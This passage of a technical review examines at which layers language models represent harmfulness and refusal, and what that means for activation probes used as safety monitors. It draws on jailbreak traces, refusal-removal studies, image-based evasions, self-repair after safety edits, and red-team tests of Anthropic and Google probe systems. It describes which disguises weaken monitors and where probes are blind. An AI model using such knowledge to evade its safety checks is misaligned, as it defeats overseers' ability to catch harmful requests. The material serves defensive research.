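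Some of the misses probably come from the detector's small training set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. On a moderation data set from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught only 21.5% of sexual content. After Zhao and colleagues added about 50 such examples, it caught 94.1%. The hidden states must already have held the information, but the original average for harmful prompts did not capture it. In Llorente-Saguer's separate test on mostly undisguised requests, Latent Guard had an AUROC of 0.959 but caught only 57.6% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

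Latent Guard reads only one token position but averages over every layer. Its success on Llama-2 therefore shows that a harm signal survived in at least one layer, but not that a check at layer 8 would have detected it.

### Removing refusal but keeping recognition

Fine-tuning can also make a model comply. After Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers, the models began to accept new harmful instructions too. The harm score at the end of the request barely changed, so an external check that reads this signal could still work after such fine-tuning.

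Some of the refusal signal also remained. Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the end of the template for harmless instructions and for harmful ones that the fine-tuned models now accepted. Steering along the difference still caused refusals. Fine-tuning may therefore have left this difference in place but stopped it from leading to refusal.

Llorente-Saguer tested whether models still recognize harmful requests after other developers have permanently removed their refusal direction. Across four model families, a harm direction fitted on the modified models performed within 0.003 AUROC of one fitted on the intact models. A direction fitted on an intact model also worked almost as well on its modified version. Most of these models had about one billion parameters or fewer, and the prompts were plain English requests without jailbreaks.

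After further training, an old probe can miss a signal that is still present in the model. In Gemma-3, training the base model into a chat model rotated the harm direction by 73 degrees. A direction fitted on the base model then caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 75.1% for one fitted on the chat model. The other three families showed much smaller losses. A developer who retrains a model should therefore retest its probe, and probably refit it, even if harm remains just as readable.

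*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that producing harmful text is partly separate from both recognition and refusal. The researchers zeroed roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, chosen because they supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. This greatly reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks, including when the model could no longer refuse. The models could still identify harmful requests and explain the danger, although they tended at first to refuse these tasks too.

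Orgad and colleagues also found that refusal depended on a short run of neighbouring layers, while the weights behind harmful answers were spread more widely. A jailbreak may therefore need to disrupt only a few layers to stop a refusal, even though many layers contribute to the harmful answer that follows.

### Skipping layers that respond to jailbreaks

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* tested layer skipping as a defence against jailbreaks, but the results also bear on which layers contribute to a harmful answer. A separate classifier at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B estimated the probability that the prompt was a jailbreak. The researchers skipped every layer where the estimate exceeded 0.7, so the skipped layers varied by prompt. Skipping these layers entirely stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, while skipping only their attention blocks stopped 61 and did at least as much damage to harmless prompts.

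The researchers used a version of the model that had already lost its refusal training, so that any improvement would come from the skipping. Because this version had little refusal left, the experiment cannot show later layers overriding it. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked asked the model to adopt a persona and repeated the instruction throughout the prompt.

The results suggest that the flagged layers contributed to the harmful answers, but they do not show that those layers had a special role. Skipping enough layers would break any answer, and broken answers to jailbreaks counted as successes. The harmless prompts are a weak control because the classifiers probably flagged fewer layers for them. The results table has no row for the unmodified model or for skipping an equal number of random layers. Skipping random layers would be an especially useful comparison because the classifiers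 could distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts even in early layers, perhaps by their style. The paper itself warns that a layer where the two are easy to separate does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

### What a check should read

An external check that measures the refusal signal can be bypassed if later layers override that signal. A check that measures the harmfulness signal should still catch many jailbreaks that weaken refusal, as Latent Guard did with suffix and template jailbreaks in Llama-2. It remains vulnerable to persuasion and other disguises that change the harmfulness signal itself.

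The harmfulness and refusal signals may be hard to separate at the depths where developers often put checks. Chua and colleagues found that the two directions in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B were most alike around layer 12 and diverged most between layers 20 and 28. A probe in the middle of the network could therefore measure a mixture of the two. Reading the hidden state at the end of the request gives some protection even there, because the template tokens come later and cannot affect it, but a jailbreak can still change that state by altering the request or the text before it.

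Chua and colleagues also tried to repair the model's own refusal by training the two signals to rise together, mainly in layers 25 to 28 of the Llama model. The average success rate of jailbreaks fell by a factor of 4.67 in the Llama model and 4.75 in a Qwen model. This fits the idea that many jailbreaks work because later layers fail to turn recognition into refusal. However, the training also rewarded refusals directly, so the link between the signals may explain only part of the drop.

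Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found in *Who's asking?* that harmful content can be present in earlier layers even when the final answer is safe. A check that blocks a request whenever it detects such content will therefore block some requests that the model would have handled safely by itself.

Developers can find out which signal a probe measures by testing it on the model's mistakes, as Zhao and colleagues did. If the probe gives high scores to harmless requests that the model refuses and low scores to harmful requests that the model answers, it is mostly measuring refusal and will tend to fail when the model does.

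## Cases where later layers assemble or restore meaning

A few studies have traced a model's computation step by step. Some found that later layers assembled a meaning that earlier layers lacked, and others found that later layers compensated for something researchers had removed from earlier ones. Most of this work used harmless questions, so the consequences for a safety check usually have to be inferred.

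### A dangerous word that formed only in the reply

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces in detail one jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, built from 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or requests for dangerous weapons. The substitute does not reproduce the original exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add the difference back as "error nodes", which they cannot interpret. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. They can then calculate how much each active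 feature contributes to later features and to the next token. They remove the weak links and call the result an attribution graph.

The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen features in the original and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For a plain question about how to make a bomb, the graph showed the model recognizing the harmful request in stages. Features for "bomb" and "make" combined to activate features for making a bomb, which activated features for dangerous weapon requests. Those features led to general features for harmful requests and refusals, and the model declined.

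The jailbreak prompt made the same request but hid the word in a short puzzle. The model's first output was the hidden word, but the graph suggests that the model had not identified the word internally before answering. Several groups of features worked in parallel, each extracting letters from one part of the puzzle and raising the probability of outputs with those letters. Their effects added up only in the final scores over the vocabulary, and the model never formed a representation of the whole word. Misspelt versions of the word had a probability of about 10%, which would be odd if the model had already identified it.

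A check that read only the prompt would probably have missed this request at any layer, even a late one. Some features did show faint traces of danger. One feature that responds most strongly to text about making weapons was active on the request, and two features related to harm or refusal reached about 2% of their level on the plain question. A probe might combine such traces, or learn to treat word puzzles as suspicious, but the study did not test probes.

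Once the model had produced the word, the early layers could process it like any other token, but the model still did not refuse. The two most relevant harm features reached only about 30% and 10% of the maximum they had reached on the plain question. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that attention had failed to connect the word with the user's request for instructions. To test this, they activated a "make a bomb" feature on the word, at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply. This activated the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse at once. Activating features for bombs in general had much less effect and never made refusal the most likely outcome.

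The model then began its answer by restating the request in its own words. At that point, the bomb-making features were roughly 80% as active as on the plain question, but the probability of an immediate refusal was only about 5%. The model gave some information and refused at the start of the next sentence. In the graph, features that mark a new sentence combined with the harmful-request features to produce the refusal. Until then, the tendency to finish a grammatical and consistent sentence had evidently been stronger than the tendency to refuse.

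This reply therefore contains both failures. The harmful meaning was missing while the model read the prompt, and after the restatement it was present, but the model still answered. A check on the prompt alone would have let the whole reply through, but a check on every token of the reply could plausibly have flagged the restatement before the model gave any instructions.

Lindsey and colleagues also describe a case in which assembly worked. The model refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with two household chemicals that give off a toxic gas when mixed, although it would advertise either one alone. An early probe trained on ordinary harmful requests might well have scored the refused prompt as safe. With suitable training data, a linear probe could learn this rule, unlike the one in the exclusive-or example, because the danger arises when both chemicals are present.

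### Facts that the model combines on the way up

Neither of those cases includes layer numbers that a developer could use to place a check. The best evidence on layer numbers comes from two-step recall, as in the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", where the performer is the bridge and the spouse is the answer.

*Hopping Too Late* drew on 82,020 such questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, the researchers discarded questions that the model could answer with part of the question missing, since these might not require two steps. They then used Patchscopes to find out when each name appeared. This method copies a hidden state from the question into a second prompt, which leads the model to describe what that state represents. If the model names the performer, the bridge counts as decodable at the layer the state came from.

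The table shows the average layer at which each name first became decodable, for questions the model answered correctly. The researchers looked for the bridge at the end of the phrase describing it and for the answer at the last token of the question. The last column gives the answer's layer as a share of the model's depth.

| Model | Layers | Bridge | Answer | Answer's depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
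| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 51% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 42% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 38% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 44% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 38% |

In a separate test, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the end of the bridge phrase, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. The results, together with two ways of decoding the states, showed that information about the bridge moves to the last token mostly in the middle layers.

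If harmful requests follow the same pattern, a last-token check at a quarter of the model's depth would usually run before the model has resolved an indirectly described subject, while a check at 50% to 60% of the depth would usually run afterward. This late assembly would therefore be a problem mainly for checks in the lower part of the network.

The comparison may overstate how well checks work. Patchscopes can extract more than a linear probe can because the model processes the copied state through more layers. In the early layers, Patchscopes could name the bridge even when the logit lens did not rank the name among the most likely words. A linear probe might therefore need a later layer than the table suggests. The averages also leave out many cases, since Patchscopes found the bridge in only 46% to 75% of the correctly answered questions.

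Lindsey and colleagues showed that a later step can depend on an intermediate result. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". But the attribution graph also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

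Shortcuts may matter more in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps in GPT-J-6B and Llama-3-8B. On two-step questions they found the usual order, with the bridge decodable before the answer. On four-step questions in Llama-3-8B, the final answer became decodable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became decodable at its own position (layer 5.6). They suggest that shallow layers recall likely answers from the wording as a whole, and that deeper attention layers then select among them. An early check might therefore have access to a rough guess at a dangerous subject that the prompt doesn't name. However, decoding from such shallow layers is noisy, and a guess that is one of several candidates may be too weak to trigger a flag.

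Later layers can also fail to assemble the meaning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models invented facts, which ruled out memorised answers. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) suggests one reason. A model can learn to produce a name as the output of the first step without learning to use it as an input to the second. Adding training examples that map each name to itself restored the two-step reasoning.

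*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports, based on the logit lens, that the model studied moved from the first step to the second at layer 5, after which the final answer grew more probable. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this work, describes depth as the main bottleneck and reports that accuracy improved substantially when researchers let lower layers reuse results from higher ones.

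These failures also limit the danger. A model that cannot work out what an indirect request refers to usually cannot give a useful answer, so little harm results if a check misses the request. The puzzle jailbreak is an exception, because the model could spell out the word without first identifying it, and then use its own output to continue.

### Harmful images and safety learned from text

Many models that accept images combine a text model with a separate vision encoder, which turns a picture into vectors that the text model can process. These models inherit much of their safety training from the text model. The vectors for a harmful picture might therefore be in a form that does not trigger the layers that normally produce a refusal.

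*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang et al., 2024) compared how three models responded to 20,531 images and to captions describing the same content. The images covered seven categories, including guns, blood and alcohol. On average across the categories, the models resisted 75%, 33% and 23% of the captions but less than 5% of the images. The task was to describe the harmful content, and a description of a bottle of wine, for example, poses little danger, so these figures are a poor measure of real harm. The gap between text and images is still informative because the content was nearly the same.

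To find where refusals began, they applied the logit lens at every layer and looked for the first layer at which an apology gained more probability than any other word:

D(j) = log [P(j) / P(j−1)]

Here P(j) is a word's probability when read from layer j. Attention from the last token to harmful words was also highest at these layers, and blocking it there weakened refusals more than blocking it elsewhere in the network.

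The hidden states for images and their captions were not very similar at the same layers. When Xu, Pang and colleagues added the average caption state to every image token, the models refused many more images, especially when it was added at those layers. They concluded that poor alignment between images and text prevents the safety mechanism from working. But adding the caption state also gives the model the harmful text in another form, so some increase in refusals was to be expected. The experiment shows that these layers can still trigger a refusal on an image prompt, but it is weaker evidence about why they normally don't.

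Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the text expressed the harm, but to only 53.3% when the harm was in the image. In 37% of the 200 failures they examined by hand, the model ignored the dangerous item. In the other 63%, it responded to the item without treating it as a safety concern. In one reply, it identified a firearm and then gave general advice on changing its parts.

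The refusal signal in Qwen3-VL-8B was strongest between layers 19 and 30. In those layers, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention paid to text, while the harmful parts of images received 3.0% of the attention paid to the image. These percentages are only roughly comparable because they have different denominators, and an image may contain many more tokens than a short request.

Xiao and colleagues also took the average hidden state of harmful text requests the model had refused and subtracted the average for image requests it had wrongly answered. Adding the difference to the hidden states of image requests made refusals more likely. At layer 16, just below the layers where refusal was strongest, the effect was much larger on risky images than on harmless ones. The model therefore seems to distinguish the two at that depth, at least enough for the added signal to affect them differently.

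Text inside an image is a partial exception. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models on harmful images paired with innocent questions, and nine refused less than 26% of the time. Refusal rates were higher, at 10% to 60%, when the image showed harmful text. The paper attributes the difference to the models reading the words, which activates the safety mechanism they learned from text. If so, the harmful meaning becomes recognisable somewhere inside the network, but the refusal rates do not show at which layer.

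The weakness extends to video. *V-DEAL* (2026) found that, in six models, harmful footage paired with an innocent question usually produced a weaker refusal signal than openly harmful text. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the refusal signal collapsed in the middle layers when image and text conflicted.

Harm can be detectable in a model's activations even when the refusal signal is weak. In *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026), safe and unsafe inputs could remain separable in deeper layers even where steering along the difference barely changed the model's behaviour. An external check trained on images might therefore catch many requests that the model answers. A check trained only on text might miss them at every depth, and none of these studies shows a text-trained probe detecting a harmful image only in the upper layers. For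 images, adding pictures to the check's training data seems more promising than moving the check to a different layer.

### Repairs after an edit

So far the later layers have been adding meaning that was not there before. They can also compensate when researchers remove something from an earlier part of the model, an effect known as self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) is one of several studies of it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) gives a toy model in which the output is the sum of an earlier contribution x and a later one f:

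y = x + f

Suppose x is normally 3, and a researcher sets it to 0. The output stays the same in two quite different situations.

| Situation | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, normal run | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Erasure, after removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, normal run | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Self-repair, after removal | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With erasure, the later component always cancels the earlier one, so removing x makes no difference. With self-repair, the later component does nothing in a normal run and compensates only when x is missing. The model may therefore still have used what an edit removed, even if the edit doesn't change the answer.

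Some safety mechanisms edit activations, for example by removing a harmful component at layer 8 and letting the model continue. Later layers may restore some of what the edit removed, so its success depends on them. A check that only reads the activations does not have this weakness, because later layers cannot change its score.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that something similar happens in unedited runs. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against that of the layer just below, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if two neighbouring contributions have the same length, the second cancels about 20% of the first. The effect varied widely between directions. The next layer cancelled the contribution completely in one set of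 directions and reinforced it in a smaller set.

The correction also grew when the researchers strengthened the earlier layer's contribution. They suggest this helps explain why steering often requires extreme strength. An edit along a heavily corrected direction might lose much of its effect within a single layer. The researchers do not say whether the harmfulness or refusal directions are among those heavily corrected.

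The practical problem is smaller for a check that only reads representations. A probe at one layer may pick up a tentative signal that the next layer removes, which could cause a false alarm or make probes at neighbouring layers give different scores.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also shows signs of compensation. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the model's attention heads to stop it from repeating a name it had seen earlier in the text. They needed fewer than half as many alterations when they prevented the remaining heads from changing their attention patterns. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a head in a later layer takes over, but they left a fuller test to future work.

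Recovery can also happen over the course of a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant subjects while the models answered questions. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B broke off, wrote that something was wrong and returned to the question, even though the steering continued. Smaller models did this less often. The researchers identified 26 internal features associated with the behaviour, and switching these off reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. Such resistance could protect a model from tampering with its activations, but it could also undo a developer's safety edit.

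These experiments involved names and irrelevant subjects, so they don't show how often a model would restore a harmful meaning that a safety edit had removed. A developer can reduce the risk by repeating the edit at every layer. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction this way, so later layers could not restore the signal along that direction, though they could still have restored it along another.

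### How often this happens

None of these studies measures how often harmful requests slip past an early check because their meaning forms later. Two-step recall is common enough to measure across hundreds of questions per model, but those questions were harmless. The failures with images are frequent on safety benchmarks, but they may reflect harm that a text-trained check would miss at every layer. The studies trace only one example of a jailbreak from prompt to refusal, in one model, and it was only partly effective.

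Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but don't claim the mechanisms are typical. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Prompts the method handles well may differ systematically from the rest.

The method is also weak on some of the points that matter most for the jailbreak. Its graphs show only active features, so they could not explain why the refusal features stayed inactive after the model had written the dangerous word. It takes attention patterns as given, but the failure seems to have been in attention. Kamath and colleagues later extended the method to show which pairs of features make an attention head attend to a particular token, and demonstrated this on tasks such as completing names and answering multiple-choice questions.

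Even the finding that the model never represented the whole word is somewhat uncertain. The relevant features were active on the plain question, so their absence from the puzzle is meaningful. But part of the computation is in the error nodes, where a representation of the word could go unnoticed. With another disguised request, which the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and Anthropic's researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This kind of tracing is least reliable on unusual wording, where late formation seems most likely.

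## Detectors that read one layer compared with detectors that read many

Detectors that combine many layers of a model usually catch more harmful text than detectors that read one. This is weaker evidence than it seems that signs of harm form in late layers. When Jiao and Anderson cut off the top 14 of a model's 36 layers, their cross-layer detector kept most of its advantage. Google also fixed the worst failure of its probes, which read a single middle layer, without having them read any other layer.

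### What a gain from extra layers can mean

If a detector that combines all the layers beats a probe on the best single layer, late-emerging harm can't fully explain the gain. If harm usually became readable only in the upper layers, a probe there would beat a probe lower down, and a detector would get worse without those layers. But the lower layers would have nothing to add, so combining all the layers would do no better than probing the best upper layer.

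One possibility is that combining layers averages out noise. Suppose two layers each give harmful prompts an average score of 1 and harmless prompts an average score of 0, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Either layer alone then has an AUROC of about 0.76. If ρ is the correlation between the noise in the two layers, the average of their scores has

AUROC = Φ(1/√(1 + ρ))

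where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ρ = 0.9, as might be the case for neighbouring layers, the AUROC barely rises, to 0.77. With independent noise it reaches 0.84. The detector improves although both layers carry exactly the same harm signal.

Detectors at different layers may also catch different prompts. If some prompts are detectable only near the top and others only lower down, a combined detector catches both groups. Prompts whose signal forms late, even if they are a minority, could therefore contribute to the combined detector's gain over a single-layer one. The size of the gain doesn't show how much they contribute, but removing the upper layers from the combined detector gives some idea.

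### Adding layers and taking them away

Jiao and colleagues built a cross-layer detector called SIREN. They trained a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and kept only the entries of the hidden state with the largest weights. They then multiplied the entries from layer l by

α(l) = (f(l) − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

where f(l) is the F1 of that layer's probe on validation data, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest F1 of any layer. The worst layer thus gets a weight of zero and the best a weight of one. Finally, they joined the entries from all the layers and trained a small neural network on them. On Qwen3-4B the average F1 was 86.7, about 8 points above the best single-layer probe.

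Some of those 8 points may come from the type of classifier rather than the number of layers. The single-layer probes were linear, whereas SIREN's final classifier was a neural network, which can also use combinations such as the exclusive-or. A neural network on the best layer alone would have been a fairer comparison. In another experiment, adding detectors built on two smaller models, each weaker on its own, raised the average F1 from 86.7 to 87.7, which suggests that variety helps even without greater depth.

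Jiao and Anderson make more useful comparisons, on transcripts of AI agents. They tested an average of several probes as well as a single probe and a cross-layer detector. The table gives the mean F1 over six benchmarks, first with all six represented in the training data and then with each benchmark left out of training in turn.

| Detector | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B, benchmark left out | Llama-3.1-8B, benchmark left out |
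|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single probe | 80.7 | 81.6 | 62.6 | 58.3 |
| Average of several probes | 85.4 | 85.1 | 63.3 | 62.2 |
| Cross-layer detector | 86.2 | 85.4 | 65.7 | 63.5 |

On familiar benchmarks, averaging a few probes gave most of the improvement. The cross-layer detector scored only 0.8 points higher on Qwen3-4B, and its 95% confidence interval was ±1.7 points. However, the average may also have mixed layers, so it isn't a pure single-layer control. Its probes came from a pool that varied in layer, how the probe combined tokens, and the strength of the penalty on large weights. The cross-layer detector also averaged several classifiers and could use neural networks.

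The truncation test avoids much of this difficulty because it keeps the general method and changes which layers are available. On Qwen3-4B, the cross-layer detector still scored 85.3 without the 14 layers above layer 22, while the single probe at layer 22 scored 80.7. The full detector beat the single probe by 5.5 points, so 4.6 of those points were available without the top 14 layers, and those layers added the other 0.9. If harmful meaning had often formed in the top 39% of the network, removing those layers should have lowered the score more.

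Of these comparisons, this result is the best evidence that the signal a detector needs rarely forms only after a mid-network check. It doesn't apply to a check at layer 8, because the truncated detector could still use every layer up to 61% of the model's depth. An average over six benchmarks could also hide a small group of transcripts in which the signal is detectable only near the final layers.

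The results vary by benchmark. On AgentDojo, where the danger is that an agent obeys an instruction planted in its data, the single probe scored 65.1, the average of probes 71.0 and the full cross-layer detector 76.9. On TraceSafe, which covers faulty or dangerous tool calls, the average of probes scored 88.7 and the cross-layer detector 86.5. A separate AgentDojo score for the truncated detector would show whether the upper layers matter more for judging where an instruction came from.

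The best layer for a probe also depends on what the model has learned to do. Jiao and Anderson trained the same two models to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and then fitted new probes. The best layer moved from 22 to 33 in the Qwen model, and from 16 to 32, the last layer, in the Llama model. Training a model to state a verdict seems to make harm easiest to detect near the output, where the model has to state that verdict. Developers who retest a probe after retraining a model should therefore also recheck which layer works best.

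### Layers with different blind spots

Liu and colleagues chose layers for their fused detector because they responded differently to disguises. They first discarded layers whose probes separated harmful from harmless text poorly. They then recorded each remaining layer's probe scores under a range of disguises. Starting with the best-performing layer, they added another only if its scores differed enough from those of the layers already chosen. They then trained one small classifier on the combined hidden states.

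In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, this procedure selected layers 1, 3, 6, 8, 14 and 20. Five of the six are in the lower half, and none is in the top quarter. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which also has 28 layers, it selected seven layers, the highest of which was 21. By this criterion, the top layers added little to the others. The criterion may favour low layers, though, because vocabulary alone can separate the two classes in this study's training data.

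Liu and colleagues' main reason for combining layers is that different layers rarely miss the same prompts. For example, early layers can compensate when upper layers miss a prompt that opens with disguising text. When attackers adapted their prompts to the defence, the detector that combined layers stayed above 94% accuracy, while moderation based on the model's output fell below 70%. This comparison shows an advantage over reading the output, but not how much of that advantage came from using several layers.

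### Anthropic's probe on every layer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the most prominent detector that reads all layers, which is part of a system from Anthropic. A constitutional classifier is a detector trained on synthetic conversations that follow a written list of permitted and prohibited content. In this system, the rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

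For each token, the probe joins the hidden states from every layer of the protected model into one vector and computes a linear score from it. Even in a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, this takes only about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

Training such a probe to watch a conversation as it unfolds poses a problem. The label applies to the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with many harmless tokens. Ordinary training would push the probe towards uncertain scores on those openings, because the same openings also occur in harmless exchanges. The researchers therefore averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens and gave each position t a weight in the training loss:

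weight(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s))

where z(t) is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions s. If three positions have averaged scores of −2, −2 and 3, the third gets 98.7% of the weight. The probe can then give the harmless opening a low score at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, so the probe pays heavily for a confident false alarm.

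The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful information out of a model. No exchanges from these people were in the training data. The researchers set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes on fewer layers did consistently worse.

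This shows that reading many layers can be worthwhile in a large commercial model, but it doesn't show why, because removing layers also leaves the probe with fewer numbers and less opportunity to average out noise. Comparing equal numbers of lower and upper layers would tell us more about whether the relevant information forms in later layers. The attackers in these recorded exchanges also had no chance to adjust to the probe.

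An earlier Anthropic study, by Cunningham and colleagues in 2025, offers evidence on whether a model's last layers lose information about harm. In early experiments, probes performed consistently well right up to the final layer. The researchers then retrained copies of the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers as classifiers. Each classifier started from the original model's hidden state at the point where the copy began, so retraining more layers meant starting from an earlier state. This should have helped if the last layers had been discarding useful information about harm. The researchers found no clear trend, and any improvement was within the variation between training runs.

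This result is evidence against later layers losing much of the harm signal, at least in that model and for requests about biological weapons. It doesn't rule out the signal forming in later layers, because a classifier with 16 layers of its own could complete any computation that was unfinished where it branched off.

### Google's probes on one middle layer

Kramár and colleagues read only one layer, from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They applied their probes to prompts, whereas Anthropic applied its probes to whole exchanges about other subjects, so we can't tell from the two sets of error rates whether one layer is enough. The Google study does include a useful comparison of different methods of combining tokens from the same layer.

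To keep costs down, the researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts. They then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or within large amounts of code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table gives percentages and includes Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the text, for comparison.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
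|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 |
| Probe found by automated search | 4.8 | 1.7 | 32.1 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but a few harmful tokens can still get too little weight among a million others. The sliding-window version computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest result. This cut the share of long attacks that were missed from 87.9% to 3.0%. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the training resources.

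The hidden states at that layer contained a usable signal, but the probe lost it by averaging. Reading the wrong token position causes similar misses. The failure of a single probe design, even with a 99.1% miss rate, is therefore not enough to conclude that harmful meaning forms only in later layers.

Even with a better design, the sliding-window probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Used as classifiers, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7% and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.9%. Both language models process the text through all of their layers, so stopping at too early a layer can't explain all of these misses. The probe could have missed more than Flash partly because the relevant information forms in layers after the one it reads. But Flash also had written instructions and could use what it had learned about cyberattacks, whereas the probe learned only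 from its training examples.

### Passing doubtful cases to a second detector

Both companies combine a probe with a language model that reads the text. In Anthropic's version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the all-layer probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

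The first stage only escalates exchanges, so its threshold can be low without causing many refusals. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic as a shadow deployment, scoring exchanges without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. According to Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the computation.

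People paid to break the system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. The researchers defined this as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack got answers to all eight questions in that much detail.

One such vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate for any of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, but a single event is weak evidence for a ranking. An earlier two-stage system, which used two text classifiers and no probe, had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The red-teaming therefore doesn't establish that adding the probe made the system safer, but it suggests that the new system was about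 as safe as the earlier one. The new system also needed only an eighth of the computation.

The recorded attacks provide better evidence that a probe and a text classifier complement each other. Together they missed fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of text classifiers did. The probe's scores also correlated less with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which may make the results look slightly better than they should, although equal weights worked nearly as well for the best pair.

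Combining detectors with less correlated errors can help even if the system never averages their scores. In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues sometimes got slightly better results from a two-stage system than from the stronger classifier alone. They attributed this to the first stage removing many of the second stage's potential false alarms but few of its correct detections. The same mechanism could explain much of the benefit of combining layers.

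Kramár and colleagues' system passes prompts that score below a low probe threshold, flags those that score above a high one, and sends the rest to a language model. Referring about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide and overlapped.

A two-stage detector can catch a harmful prompt only if the first stage flags it. If the first stage is a probe that reads one middle layer, and the harm becomes readable only in later layers, the prompt gets a low score and never reaches the second detector. Lowering the threshold would help only if the prompt left some trace at the probed layer. A first stage that reads all the layers, like Anthropic's, doesn't have this particular weakness.

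Anthropic's publications differ on whether probes are especially hard to fool. Anthropic argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) were more cautious, warning that probes might do worse under direct attack because they are part of the model under attack. The later red-teaming tested the probe and the text classifier together, so its results don't show how well the probe resists attack on its own. Jailbreaks such as persuasion and code disguise can weaken the harm signal itself, which favors the more cautious view.

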